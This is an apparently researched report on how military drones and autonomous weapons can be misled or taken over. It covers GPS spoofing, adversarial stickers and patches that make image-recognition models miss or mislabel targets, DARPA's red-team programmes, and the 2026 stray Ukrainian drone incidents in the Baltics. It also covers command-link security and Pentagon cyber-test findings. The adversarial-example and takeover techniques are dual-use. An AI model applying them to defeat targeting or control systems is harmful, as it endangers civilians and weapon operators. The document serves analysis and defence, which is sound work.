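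False radio signals can't affect inertial navigation directly, but *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists research in which sound waves disturbed a drone's sensors. Drift is a more serious limitation. A good aircraft system might drift by a kilometre or two in an hour, and the small, cheap sensors in most drones do far worse. For a long flight, a designer can pay for better sensors, accept a larger miss, or correct the error using an outside source, which an opponent could fake.

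Comparing sensors helps limit this risk and works well against sudden jumps in the satellite readings, but small discrepancies are harder to handle because ordinary GPS readings are always slightly wrong. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* points out that most defences for single drones ignore false shifts of up to about ten metres because they can't distinguish them from normal error. That tolerance is often safe for one drone, but it may not be for drones flying in close formation or for a weapon whose target is next to a hospital.

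A drone can navigate without satellites by photographing the ground and matching the photographs to stored images or maps. This gives it an absolute position, so the error doesn't keep growing as it does with motion sensors. But the method needs recognisable terrain, so it works badly over open water, and it can fail in fog or cloud or when snow or shelling has changed the landscape. A thermal camera helps at night. According to Scientific American, GPS became central to drone navigation because it stays accurate in all weathers, unlike the alternatives.

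Detecting spoofing doesn't tell a drone where it is. Shepard and colleagues proposed that a navigation system should count as spoof-resistant if, in each of four standard laboratory attacks, it either was unaffected or could detect the attack. They wanted detection to be paired with a way of flying without GPS. A drone that discards false signals may avoid being diverted, but it then has to cope without GPS, much like a drone whose receiver is jammed.

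*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* suggests that aircraft might adjust their autonomy or their mission when they detect possible spoofing. For a weapon, unlike a delivery drone, this raises the question of whether to still attack. A cautious military could program its weapons not to fire when their position is in doubt. That would protect bystanders, but it would also let an opponent stop an attack just by creating that doubt. I expect armed forces to make different choices here, and they are unlikely to publish them.

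### Images that mislead a model

A weapon that reaches the right area still has to find its target. A machine-learning model that does this uses a picture's pixel values to compute a score for each category it has learned, and outputs the categories that score highly. Training adjusts the model until its scores are right for a large set of example pictures, but doesn't guarantee sensible scores for a picture designed to mislead the model. Because a picture may have millions of pixels, changes too slight for a person to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

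*SABER*, from the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, recounts that researchers had shown by 2014 that they could manipulate a model in this way if they controlled its input. On a battlefield, though, an opponent can rarely edit the picture inside a weapon and has to put something in front of the camera instead. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, gave the example of a sticker that makes a model overlook a tank or classify it as a school bus. Such a sticker has to work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and its designer may not know which model the weapon uses. A planted trigger differs because the attacker has already altered the model.

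Song, Eykholt and colleagues measured the effect of some of these difficulties in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They altered stop signs so that a detector, a model that finds and labels the objects in a scene, would miss them. In the laboratory, the detector missed the altered signs in over 85 percent of video frames. Outdoors, it missed them in 72.5 percent of frames when a printed poster covered the whole sign and in 63.5 percent when the team used stickers. A second detector, which the poster was not designed to fool, missed the sign in 85.9 percent of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2 percent outdoors.

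These rates are high, but they fell substantially when the experiment moved outdoors. They also don't translate directly into failed attacks. A weapon that follows an object through hundreds of frames may need to recognise it in only some of them, though a missed detection at the wrong moment could be enough to lose the target. The detectors in the study are old, and the figures are weak evidence of how any particular military model would perform.

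In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2022), Du, Chen and colleagues tested printed patches from closer to a drone's point of view. They placed the patches on or near cars and photographed them from above, which significantly reduced a detector's ability to find the cars. The team identified lighting, weather, season and distance to the camera as the main obstacles to doing this reliably. Cars are a reasonable stand-in for military vehicles, but the study didn't test the patches against a weapon that could approach from several directions.

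There is less evidence that an opponent can take over a weapon by making its model select something else, such as a passenger ferry. Song and colleagues obtained only preliminary results when they tried to make a detector report objects that weren't there. Braunegg and colleagues (2020) later took more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places for the APRICOT dataset. They found it very hard to keep the patches effective in uncontrolled settings. Some patches still made a detector report the object their designers had chosen, mostly when the designers had full knowledge of the detector.

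A real weapon may also have more than one sensor, and a printed pattern that confuses an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal one. Patterns and paint do not change an object's surroundings, so a weapon designed to use that context could distinguish a ferry in the water from a radar vehicle on land.

### Decoys and tyres

Decoys are much older than machine learning, and they can fool people as well as models. Ukraine built wooden copies of American rocket launchers, and a Ukrainian official told The Washington Post in 2022 that these had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. That figure comes from one side, but it is well established that decoys can draw fire. The defender in effect chooses what the missile hits, but only from among the decoys it has built. This gives less control than hijacking the missile would, but it is far easier.

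Russia's use of tyres is harder to interpret. In 2023 satellite images showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it difficult for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft from above. This is probably because the models were trained on pictures of aircraft without tyres on their wings. Russia has not explained the tyres, which may also have served as crude padding against small explosive charges.

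Some of the bombers that Ukraine attacked in Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 had tyres on their wings, which evidently didn't protect them. The raid was a weak test of whether tyres confuse an image-recognition model, because human operators had picked the targets and a person can easily recognise a bomber covered in tyres. If tyres do confuse a model, the effect may not last, since the attacker can add pictures of tyre-covered aircraft to its training data.

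### GARD and SABER

The United States has run two public research programmes on these weaknesses. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to build defences that work against broad categories of attack. DARPA's *GARD* explains that existing defences tended to stop only particular attacks, while attackers needed to know less and less about the model. The programme's budget documents called current defences "brittle" and warned that deception could let adversaries take control of autonomous systems.

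GARD's main public results are research tools, including Armory (a virtual platform for testing defences), a software toolbox for protecting and evaluating models, training material from Google Research, and the APRICOT photographs. DARPA also passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, as the work was ending. Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both stickers and noise patterns. These may well be better than earlier defences, but that doesn't establish that they are good enough for a weapon.

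DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), suggests that the agency was unsure. It starts from the observation that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). The programme page adds that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". This does not support the idea that an enemy can readily fool today's weapons, but it also gives their owners little basis for confidence.

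The SABER programme aims to build a red team, a group that plays the part of the enemy, and have it attack real machines. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a plan lasting about two years. After four months of preparation, the team spends nine months on unmanned ground vehicles, with four exercises, and then repeats the process with drones. A final stage turns the lessons into written procedures. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, argued that earlier work had focused too much on the model, since an enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

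Attacking the test machines is a more realistic task than fooling a single camera because they carry more than one kind of sensor. The ground vehicles have colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the drones have colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells applicants that the red team will have to consider effects on multiple sensors. The red team will also receive different amounts of information about the machines, so DARPA can see how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

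The latest public news is two contract announcements, neither of which reports any findings. In February 2026 DARPA awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million for work that combines physical deception, cyber security and electronic warfare (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). In May Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. DARPA does not appear to have published results from the exercises, and it may never publish the most useful ones, because a detailed account of how the red team fooled a vehicle would also help an enemy to do it.

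## What happened when Ukrainian drones strayed into NATO countries in 2026?

The fullest recent record of weapons straying into countries outside a war comes from northern Europe in 2026, when Ukraine sent long-range drones against Russia's Baltic ports. These ports handle nearly 40 percent of Russian oil and gas exports, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). The main targets were the terminals at Ust-Luga and Primorsk, on the Gulf of Finland near St Petersburg. The route from Ukraine runs close to Latvia and Estonia, and some drones strayed into Latvia, Estonia, Lithuania and Finland, which are all NATO members and among Ukraine's firmest supporters.

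### The March crashes

On 23 March a drone crashed in Lithuania, about 30 km from the Belarusian border. The prime minister confirmed the next day that it was Ukrainian and connected to an operation against Russia that night, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* reports that Lithuanian officials thought it might have been heading for Primorsk. Two days later a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia, 2 km from the Russian border, and another came down in Latvia's Krāslava district. On 29 March two more crashed in south-eastern Finland, and Ukraine apologised.

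Estonia detected fewer than ten drones on the night of 30–31 March, during another Ukrainian attack on the Ust-Luga area. Estonian World's *Estonia on drone alert after airspace breach* reports that some flew straight and others didn't, which Colonel Uku Arold of the Estonian Defence Forces took as a sign of Russian countermeasures. Allied jets followed the drones and sometimes had a chance to fire, but held back. Arold said such decisions depend partly on whether debris could hurt people or land in another country.

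### How many drones hit the oil depot in Rēzekne?

Early on 7 May, drones flew into Latvia from Russia, and at least one exploded at an oil storage site in Rēzekne, a city of about 30,000 people 40 to 50 km from the border. Four empty tanks were damaged, and firefighters quickly put out the fire, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026).

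Accounts differ on the number of drones. The first reports put one at the depot and another probably near Viļāni, west of the city, according to a Latvian public media summary that the EPP Group republished as *More drones crash in Latvia on the morning of May 7*. The ministry also counted two crashes in Latvia, with debris at the depot and a search still under way for the second site. It said a third drone had crossed the country and left. On 8 May the State Police concluded that two drones had struck the depot, according to NV's *Latvia*. The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026) reports that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have detected six drones in Latvian airspace, shot down one that went on into Russia, and lost the other five from radar near Rēzekne.

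Two drones probably hit the depot, both on 7 May. The police based their finding of two drones on the scene and the wreckage, and reached it after the early reports. Two hits at the depot would also explain why searchers had not found a second crash site elsewhere. But the inspection was preliminary, and Meduza was still reporting a single hit a week later. Kyiv Post dates the crashes to 7 and 8 May, possibly because the police made their announcement on the 8th. The Russian figure is for radar contacts rather than impacts, so it doesn't conflict with the police finding even if it is accurate.

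### Did the drones pick the tanks themselves?

Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian armed forces' centre for autonomous systems, said the drones may have mistaken the tanks in Rēzekne for similar-looking targets in Russia. Long-range drones, he said, contain elements of artificial intelligence and can search for the targets programmed into them. He raised this possibility on the day of the crash and again two weeks later, when he pointed out that both drones had hit the same spot, according to European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026).

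The idea is plausible. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, AI helps some Ukrainian drones navigate without reliable GPS and identify targets in the final phase of flight. But the ministry was describing "middle strike" drones, a term that usually refers to drones with less range than the flight to the Gulf of Finland requires. Its statement doesn't establish what the drones in Rēzekne had on board.

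The two drones could also have come down close together without recognising anything, if they had the same programmed target and the same false signals shifted their computed positions by the same amount. Hitting an oil depot would then be a coincidence, but not an absurd one, since dozens of drones strayed that year.

If Kairišs is right, no person chose the depot. Interference would have diverted the drones over the wrong country, where their software found something that resembled a target. Nobody would have taken control of the drones, but without target recognition they would more likely have landed in a field. Kairišs also said that a lost drone can't distinguish Russian forest from Latvian forest.

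No official body has confirmed the suggestion, and European Pravda describes it as one of several possible explanations. Ukraine presumably knows whether the drones carried such software, but it doesn't appear to have told the public.

### The fall of the Latvian government

Latvia's radars had detected the drones, but the armed forces did not fire because they could not be sure of sparing civilians. The authorities sent phone warnings to Rēzekne only after the crash there, and residents told Latvian Television that they had heard drones about an hour before the warning. With a parliamentary election four months away, opposition parties said they would demand the resignation of Defence Minister Andris Sprūds.

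Sprūds left office on 10 May. Meduza reports that he resigned to keep the military out of the election campaign, while Reuters reports that Prime Minister Evika Siliņa fired him over the lack of air defences. *NATO planes down suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (Hallam, 2026) reports that Siliņa then lost a coalition partner and with it her majority. She announced her resignation on 14 May, and by early June Andris Kulbergs had replaced her (France 24, *French NATO jet shoots down drone over Latvia*, 2026).

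The drones triggered the fall of Latvia's government but were not the only cause. The coalition was already deeply divided over national security, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). The public argument was mainly about Latvia's own warnings and air defences, not about who had sent the drones off course. A diverted weapon can therefore help bring down a government even when most of its politicians agree on which foreign power to blame.

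### A shootdown over Estonia and an alert in Vilnius

On 19 May a drone entered south-eastern Estonia from Russia at about noon. Two Romanian F-16s on a training flight identified it by sight and shot it down with one missile at 12:14. The drone was probably Ukrainian, and Russia was jamming and spoofing GPS heavily at the time, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace* (2026). NATO told Reuters that this was the first missile its air patrols over the Baltic states had fired in defence of the alliance since they began in 2004.

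The next day Lithuania detected an object approaching from Belarus. Vilnius airport suspended operations, and members of parliament took shelter underground. Bajarūnas reports in *Hybrid and kinetic threats posed by drones in Lithuania* that officials spent the day trying to work out the object's path, origin and possible landing place. Radar picked up more drone-like objects on 21 May. Many reports attribute the Vilnius alert to a stray Ukrainian drone, although the evidence is weaker than for Rēzekne, where police had wreckage to examine.

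False alarms added to the disruption. On 15 May, Helsinki Airport closed for several hours over a drone threat, but the Finnish armed forces later said no drone had entered Finnish airspace.

### June to November

Hubenko's *Latvia* (2026) reports that a French Rafale shot down a drone over eastern Latvia on 8 June, NATO's first shootdown in Latvian airspace. Allied jets shot down a second drone over the Balvi district on 14 August. Each time, the Latvian military blamed Russian electronic warfare the same day but did not say whose drone it was. Skraučs's *The drone shot down in Balvi Municipality* (2026) reports that six days after the August shootdown, the military announced that the drone was Ukrainian, had come from Belarus and was "most likely" under Russian interference. This wording is more cautious than that of the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Foreign drone shot down by allied fighter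 jets in Latvian airspace* (2026), which treated the cause as known before anyone had found the wreckage.

At about 1.20 a.m. on 11 November, Lithuania detected a drone coming from Belarus. It crossed briefly into Poland, turned back over Lithuania and later flew on to Latvia. NATO jets found it near Kaunas, a city of about 300,000 people, but did not fire over the built-up area. They later tried twice to destroy it and failed, and people found missile fragments in the Biržai district (Daily Baltic, *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania*, 2026). Dozens of suspected weather balloons were also moving from Belarus towards NATO's border (Euronews, *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone*, 2026). That night Ukrainian drones set fire to the port area at Ust-Luga, and at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states (Sytas and Golubkova, *Baltic nations, Finland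 issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, 2026).

On 27 November a drone of unknown origin briefly crossed into Latvia. This time Latvia launched an interceptor drone as well as calling on fighter jets, but the interceptor returned without identifying the intruder (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Estonia sounded alerts in six counties the same morning.

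A few days later, Estonian Defence Minister Martin Herem said that Ukrainian drones had entered the country's airspace 39 times on 12 days in 2026, and that six had fallen on Estonian territory (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Most of the others stayed for only minutes. Estonia may have missed some, since its radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently.

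### The antennas in Kaliningrad

Much of the public discussion of causes has focused on Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Lithuania and Poland. Darius Kuliešius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said in May that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas there from three in early 2025 to 36, and that they could falsify GPS signals up to 450 km away. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that Kuliešius did not explain how Lithuania had measured the range. Moscow has often denied interfering with navigation in Europe and accuses the West of smearing it.

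Independent research supports the Lithuanian account of where the transmitters are, though not the count of 36 or the 450 km figure. According to the defence news site C4ISRNET, a team from Gdynia Maritime University and the University of Colorado traced interference in the Baltic to two sites on the Kaliningrad coast, both next to known Russian electronic warfare units.

The range also depends on the receiver's altitude, because these signals travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth blocks them. An airliner at 11 km can receive a signal from a ground transmitter about 450 km away, but a drone at 100 metres can usually receive one only from less than 100 km away. The antennas in Kaliningrad could have affected drones passing over Lithuania, but Ust-Luga is roughly 700 km from Kaliningrad, so they are a poor explanation for drones that strayed near the Russian-Estonian border.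 If false signals misled those drones, the transmitters were probably much closer. The ship data described earlier also contained signs of spoofing around St Petersburg.

### Steering, drift or risky routes?

Ukraine maintains that Russia sends the drones into NATO countries on purpose. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said in May that Ukrainian investigations had proved it, and his ministry's spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, told Reuters that Kyiv had intelligence of this. Sybiha had already claimed in the spring to have such intelligence, according to RBC-Ukraine. Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, agreed on 22 May that Russia was "guiding these drones to NATO territory", as European Pravda's *Estonian foreign minister* (2026) reports. Less than two weeks earlier, he had said only that a Russian takeover was possible.

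Russia has a plausible motive, since the incidents strain relations between Ukraine and its allies. But Russia would have exploited accidents in the same way, so its propaganda after each crash is weak evidence that it planned them. Ukraine has not published its intelligence. In late May a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that a "serious" investigation was still under way into how Russia was making the drones veer off. Ukraine could know that Russia was responsible without knowing the method, but with the investigation unfinished, Sybiha's word "proved" sounds premature.

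The main alternative explanation is that Russia was only defending its ports. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, an article from a German political foundation, calls the claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated". It considers navigation errors caused by interference more plausible in most cases, and notes that only a few of the hundreds of drones launched at north-western Russia had strayed. The article contains no flight data, but Herem's later figures also support this explanation. Ukraine used thousands of drones against targets near Estonia during the period, so the 39 incursions amount to 2 percent at most. Incursions of a few minutes are also to be expected when drones drift across a nearby border.

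The interference seems indiscriminate too. Kuliešius said it spikes during Ukrainian drone attacks, and that online bus timetables in the Lithuanian port of Klaipėda then stop working because they depend on GPS. This looks more like an effort to defend a whole area than to target individual drones. Still, a few of the incursions could have been deliberate, even though the rate is low.

A senior Swedish military source gave Reuters a third explanation, that Ukraine deliberately flew its drones close to the Baltic border for protection, because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Kyiv denied this and said it chose routes that minimised the danger to its allies. The source was anonymous, but Sweden supports Ukraine and has no obvious reason to invent the story. The claim is hard to test because even a cautious route to Ust-Luga has to end near Estonia.

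Routes and interference can together explain an incursion, because the closer a drone flies to the border, the smaller the navigation error that will carry it across. Most of the incursions probably resulted from defensive interference with drones already near NATO territory. Herem also listed mistakes in programming the routes and damage from Russian air defences as possible causes. A drone that strayed because of a programming mistake would not have been compromised.

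There is no sharp line between steering drones and letting them drift. Russia could choose false positions that tend to push drones westwards, or notice that its defences have this effect and carry on. Either would be deliberate in a sense, but neither would require Russia to control where any particular drone came down. Ukraine's interference with the Shaheds in 2024, which sent many of them into Belarus, was ambiguous in the same way.

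### What evidence would separate the explanations

| Evidence | What it could establish | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| The route programmed into each drone | Whether Ukraine sent it close to the border or across it | Only Ukraine's assurances |
| Positions recorded on board, compared with radar tracks | Whether false signals moved the drone, and whether they led it to one place | General descriptions of a few tracks |
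| Recordings of the false signals near the drone | Whether someone adjusted them to follow that drone | Apparently nothing for these flights |
| Where all the stray drones fell, including those in Russia and at sea | Whether more reached NATO countries than drift would produce | Partial counts from NATO countries |
| Russian orders or communications | Whether Russia intended the incursions | Ukraine's claim to have intelligence |

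The last column contains little information partly because each government has reasons to keep its evidence private. Latvia refused to name the model of the drone from 14 August to avoid affecting Ukraine's defence. Estonia and Latvia opened criminal investigations into several incidents but don't appear to have published findings that establish a cause. Herem said the surviving parts of drones found in Estonia had not contradicted Ukraine's assurance that it never planned routes through Estonian airspace. This counts against deliberate trespass, but it doesn't show how close to the border the planned routes ran. Herem had no confirmed explanation for the drone that reached Estonia on 11 November after flying over Lithuania and Latvia.

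### How governments responded

Russia denied steering the drones and accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine attack from their airspace. On 19 May its foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone troops were already at Latvian bases and added that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known. Russia's ambassador told the UN Security Council that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia and its neighbours, and warned that Russia would fire back. Former president Dmitry Medvedev suggested that the Baltic states invoke NATO's mutual defence clause, Article 5, against Ukraine.

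Latvia's envoy called the ambassador's claims "pure fiction", and Meduza found no independent confirmation of them. The foreign ministers of the Nordic and Baltic countries rejected them in a joint statement, quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace. What Can be Done?*. But the accusations continued into December, when Nikolaev (2026), writing for the Russian state outlet Vesti, repeated a Russian diplomat's charge that Estonia lets its airspace be used for attacks.

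The Baltic governments publicly blamed Russia but also put pressure on Ukraine. Latvia summoned the Russian chargé d'affaires after the Rēzekne explosion, even though the drones were probably Ukrainian. Hanno Pevkur, then Estonia's defence minister, said the easiest way for the Ukrainians to keep their drones out was "to control their activities better", according to Euromaidan Press' *Estonia tells Ukraine to control its own drones* (2026). He and his Ukrainian counterpart had discussed systems that would destroy a drone when it left its course. If such a system waited for a remote order, jamming could block the order. If it acted automatically, the drone would first have to detect that it was off course, which spoofing is meant to prevent.

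Poland's defence minister also asked Ukraine to be more precise. Estonian politicians were frustrated that Kyiv played down the violations, according to OSW, a Polish research centre. Ukraine apologised several times, offered to send air defence experts and was soon in daily contact with its Baltic allies. By late June, Tsahkna was saying that allies could accept the stray drones in exchange for Russia's defeat, Kostenko (2026) reported for the Ukrainian outlet DSnews.

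NATO condemned the incidents and sent jets, but it did not threaten to retaliate. Each country decides when the alliance's patrols may fire over its territory. Latvia saw no reason even to invoke Article 4, under which members consult when one feels threatened. Ukraine's friendly relations with the alliance helped keep the response restrained, as did its admission that many of the drones were its own and the fact that most came down without doing damage. Linas Kojala, who heads a research centre in Vilnius, still saw a risk of unintended escalation, while an unnamed Baltic security official thought that Russia's threats were aimed mainly at its own public.

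Herem said that Estonia had the means to destroy drones, but that keeping those defenses ready around the clock in peacetime would take more than 1,000 people serving all year.

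## Can links, software or suppliers give an outsider control?

False satellite signals can mislead a drone without changing its software. An outsider who can send the drone commands or alter its software may be able to choose what it does. In official tests, testers who gained access to a weapon's computers often took control of them. There is much less public evidence that an enemy could gain that access while a weapon is in use. Suppliers raise a different problem because some already have access that an enemy would have to steal.

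### What protects a command link

An operator usually flies a drone from a ground station, a computer with a radio that sends commands and receives pictures and position reports. Anyone in range can pick up those signals, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can send their own. A secure link therefore has to stop outsiders from reading its messages or adding to them.

Encryption scrambles each message using a key, a long secret number, so that only someone with the key can read it. Authentication lets the drone reject forged commands. The ground station uses a key to calculate a short code from each command and sends the code with it. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. An outsider without the key can't produce the right code, and changing even one character of a genuine command makes its code wrong. The ground station also has to number or date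 each command, because otherwise an outsider could record a genuine one and send it again later.

Authentication is more important than encryption for preventing takeover, and a link can have either one without the other. Militants in Iraq were able to watch American drone video because it wasn't encrypted, but this didn't give them command of the aircraft. A link with encryption alone can still be open to tampering, since some kinds of encryption let an outsider alter a message without being able to read it.

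Neither protection prevents jamming, and both fail if the outsider gets the key. In a test described in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017), the link's security depended on the software that stored the encryption keys. A team reached the keys on board a drone and then used its own ground station to take control of the drone.

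### Why cheap drones often have less protection

Major weapons usually have approved military encryption, with dedicated hardware and staff who distribute the keys. This adds little to the price of an aircraft that costs tens of millions of dollars, but it can add a lot to the price of a drone that costs a few hundred dollars and may fly only once. Someone also has to load keys into thousands of drones and replace any shared keys when the enemy captures a drone, which happens often with small ones.

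Many small piloted drones send analogue video because it arrives with almost no delay and fades gradually as the signal weakens. Analogue video is hard to encrypt well, so in Ukraine each side can often watch the other's. Some drones there trail a thin optical cable instead of using radio, and an enemy can't jam the cable from a distance.

Commercial manufacturers design mainly for customers who want a drone that is easy to use and works with other equipment. According to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025), the common protocols between drones and ground stations don't account for misuse by adversaries or unskilled pilots, and programmers often make mistakes when implementing them. The flight software also relies on other software, such as the Linux operating system, which gives an attacker more places to look for flaws. A successful attack could crash the drone or make it carry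 out a different mission.

An army may reasonably accept weak protection on a small drone. The drone might fly for only twenty minutes, which gives an intruder little time, and the enemy can usually stop it more easily by jamming. The risk is greater if the drone flies for hours, carries a large warhead or uses the same key as every other drone in its unit. An enemy who extracts a shared key from one wreck may be able to command the rest.

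### American weapons under test, 2012–2017

Specifying better protection doesn't guarantee a secure weapon. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's security tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that nearly all the major programmes tested had flaws that could keep the weapon from carrying out its mission.

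In one test, two people got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could see their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

The testers mostly needed only basic tools. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Others looked up default passwords for commercial software on the internet, because nobody had changed them. In one system, unencrypted internal messages let an ordinary user read an administrator's login details. Some of the flaws were already known, and one programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 found in an earlier assessment.

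A Pentagon test official objected that the time needed to break a password is a poor measure of security, since a determined enemy could spend months or years trying. This is a fair criticism of the nine-second figure, but it does little to make the result more reassuring.

The operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked for several weeks without anyone detecting it, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". When a team rebooted one system, the operators didn't suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. In another case the alarm detected the intruders, but users had learned to ignore it because it was always red. This matters for attribution because the owner of a weapon that kills the wrong people may not know whether an intruder caused it.

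GAO describes no test in which a team aimed or fired a weapon. Someone who controls an operator's terminal might be able to do so, but that would depend on the weapon's other safeguards. GAO also kept the weapons' identities secret, so readers can't tell how many were drones or how much autonomy they had. The major programmes it covers range from aircraft and ships to radios and satellites.

The tests may exaggerate the danger, because the weapons were still in development and their makers could fix the flaws before troops received them. Some programme officials also complained that the testers got more information and access than an enemy would have. Officials from the test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that the extra help makes up for the testers' lack of time and money. That seems right if the attacker is a powerful state that has spent years studying a weapon,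 but less so if it is a militia.

In other ways, the tests understate the danger. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams looked for the easiest way in and didn't try to find every flaw. They generally imitated attackers of low or moderate skill, and they didn't look for counterfeit parts. One weapon relied on its contractor's company network, which the testers weren't allowed to attack.

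The biggest uncertainty is whether an enemy could get access to a weapon's computers. One weapon in GAO's review kept out remote attackers but not insiders or people who could physically reach it, such as visitors touring a ship. The tests show what people can do once they have access, but they are much weaker evidence of how often an enemy could get that access, especially to a drone that spends months in storage and then flies for two hours.

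A weapon with no direct internet connection can still be attacked through its radio or radar receivers, though GAO notes that some programme officials found the lack of a connection reassuring. Keeping weapons offline can also delay repairs. Some deployed weapons can receive software fixes only when they return to particular locations, so they may operate for long periods with known flaws.

### The Pentagon's results since then

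The Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), published newer results in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026). Of the 12 systems assessed for survivability, six passed, four failed and two passed only in part. The failures and partial passes were mainly due to vulnerability to cyber attack. Over the previous nine years, 40 of 132 systems (30 percent) had passed.

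This is weak evidence of improvement. If the true pass rate had stayed at 30 percent, six or more of 12 systems would still pass about 12 percent of the time. The office also assesses different systems every year, and survivability covers threats besides cyber attack.

More encouragingly, the Pentagon's red teams are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. The defences may have improved, but DOT&E also wants more resources for the red teams, so their own limitations may explain part of the difficulty. Most of this work concerned military networks and exercises, not individual weapons.

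Nine of DOT&E's assessments in 2025 included in-person tests of physical security at secure facilities. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that could give an intruder access to the computer systems inside. DOT&E also warns that the move to cloud computing has concentrated the risks of several missions on shared infrastructure. An intruder who got into such a system could affect many units or weapons without breaking into each one.

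Some of the gaps that GAO described in 2018 remain. DOT&E considered the testing adequate in only 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. One limitation it lists is that cyber testers were not allowed to test some networks and subsystems. DOT&E also reports that its test teams need more expertise in artificial intelligence and in systems that exchange vital data by radio, both of which autonomous weapons often depend on.

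The public may learn less in future. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop work that the law didn't require. Its civilian workforce fell from 126 posts (106 of them filled) to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions and that the changes would save $300 million a year.

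GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the cuts limit how broadly and deeply the office can oversee weapons. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These staff have an interest in a larger office, but they also do the assessments. Breaking Defense adds that the office now lacks expertise in fields including electronic warfare.

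The office also removed 90 programmes from its oversight list after Hegseth's order. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Breaking Defense reports that the list had 173 programmes in May 2025, but DOT&E reports the same number for the end of September, so it is unclear how many the office still oversees.

These cuts coincide with a push to buy weapons faster. The Pentagon has a quicker route for prototypes and urgent purchases, meant to take no more than five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route started with immature technology, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Test office staff told GAO they worried that the armed forces could use the route to avoid certain tests. Future reports could list fewer flaws because fewer people looked for them.

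### The helicopter that testers could not take over

The best evidence that designers can prevent this kind of takeover comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a DARPA research programme. DARPA's *HACMS* describes how the programme's testers began by remotely taking over a hobbyist quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune to cyber attack, but the testers quickly got into its computers and from there into its flight controls.

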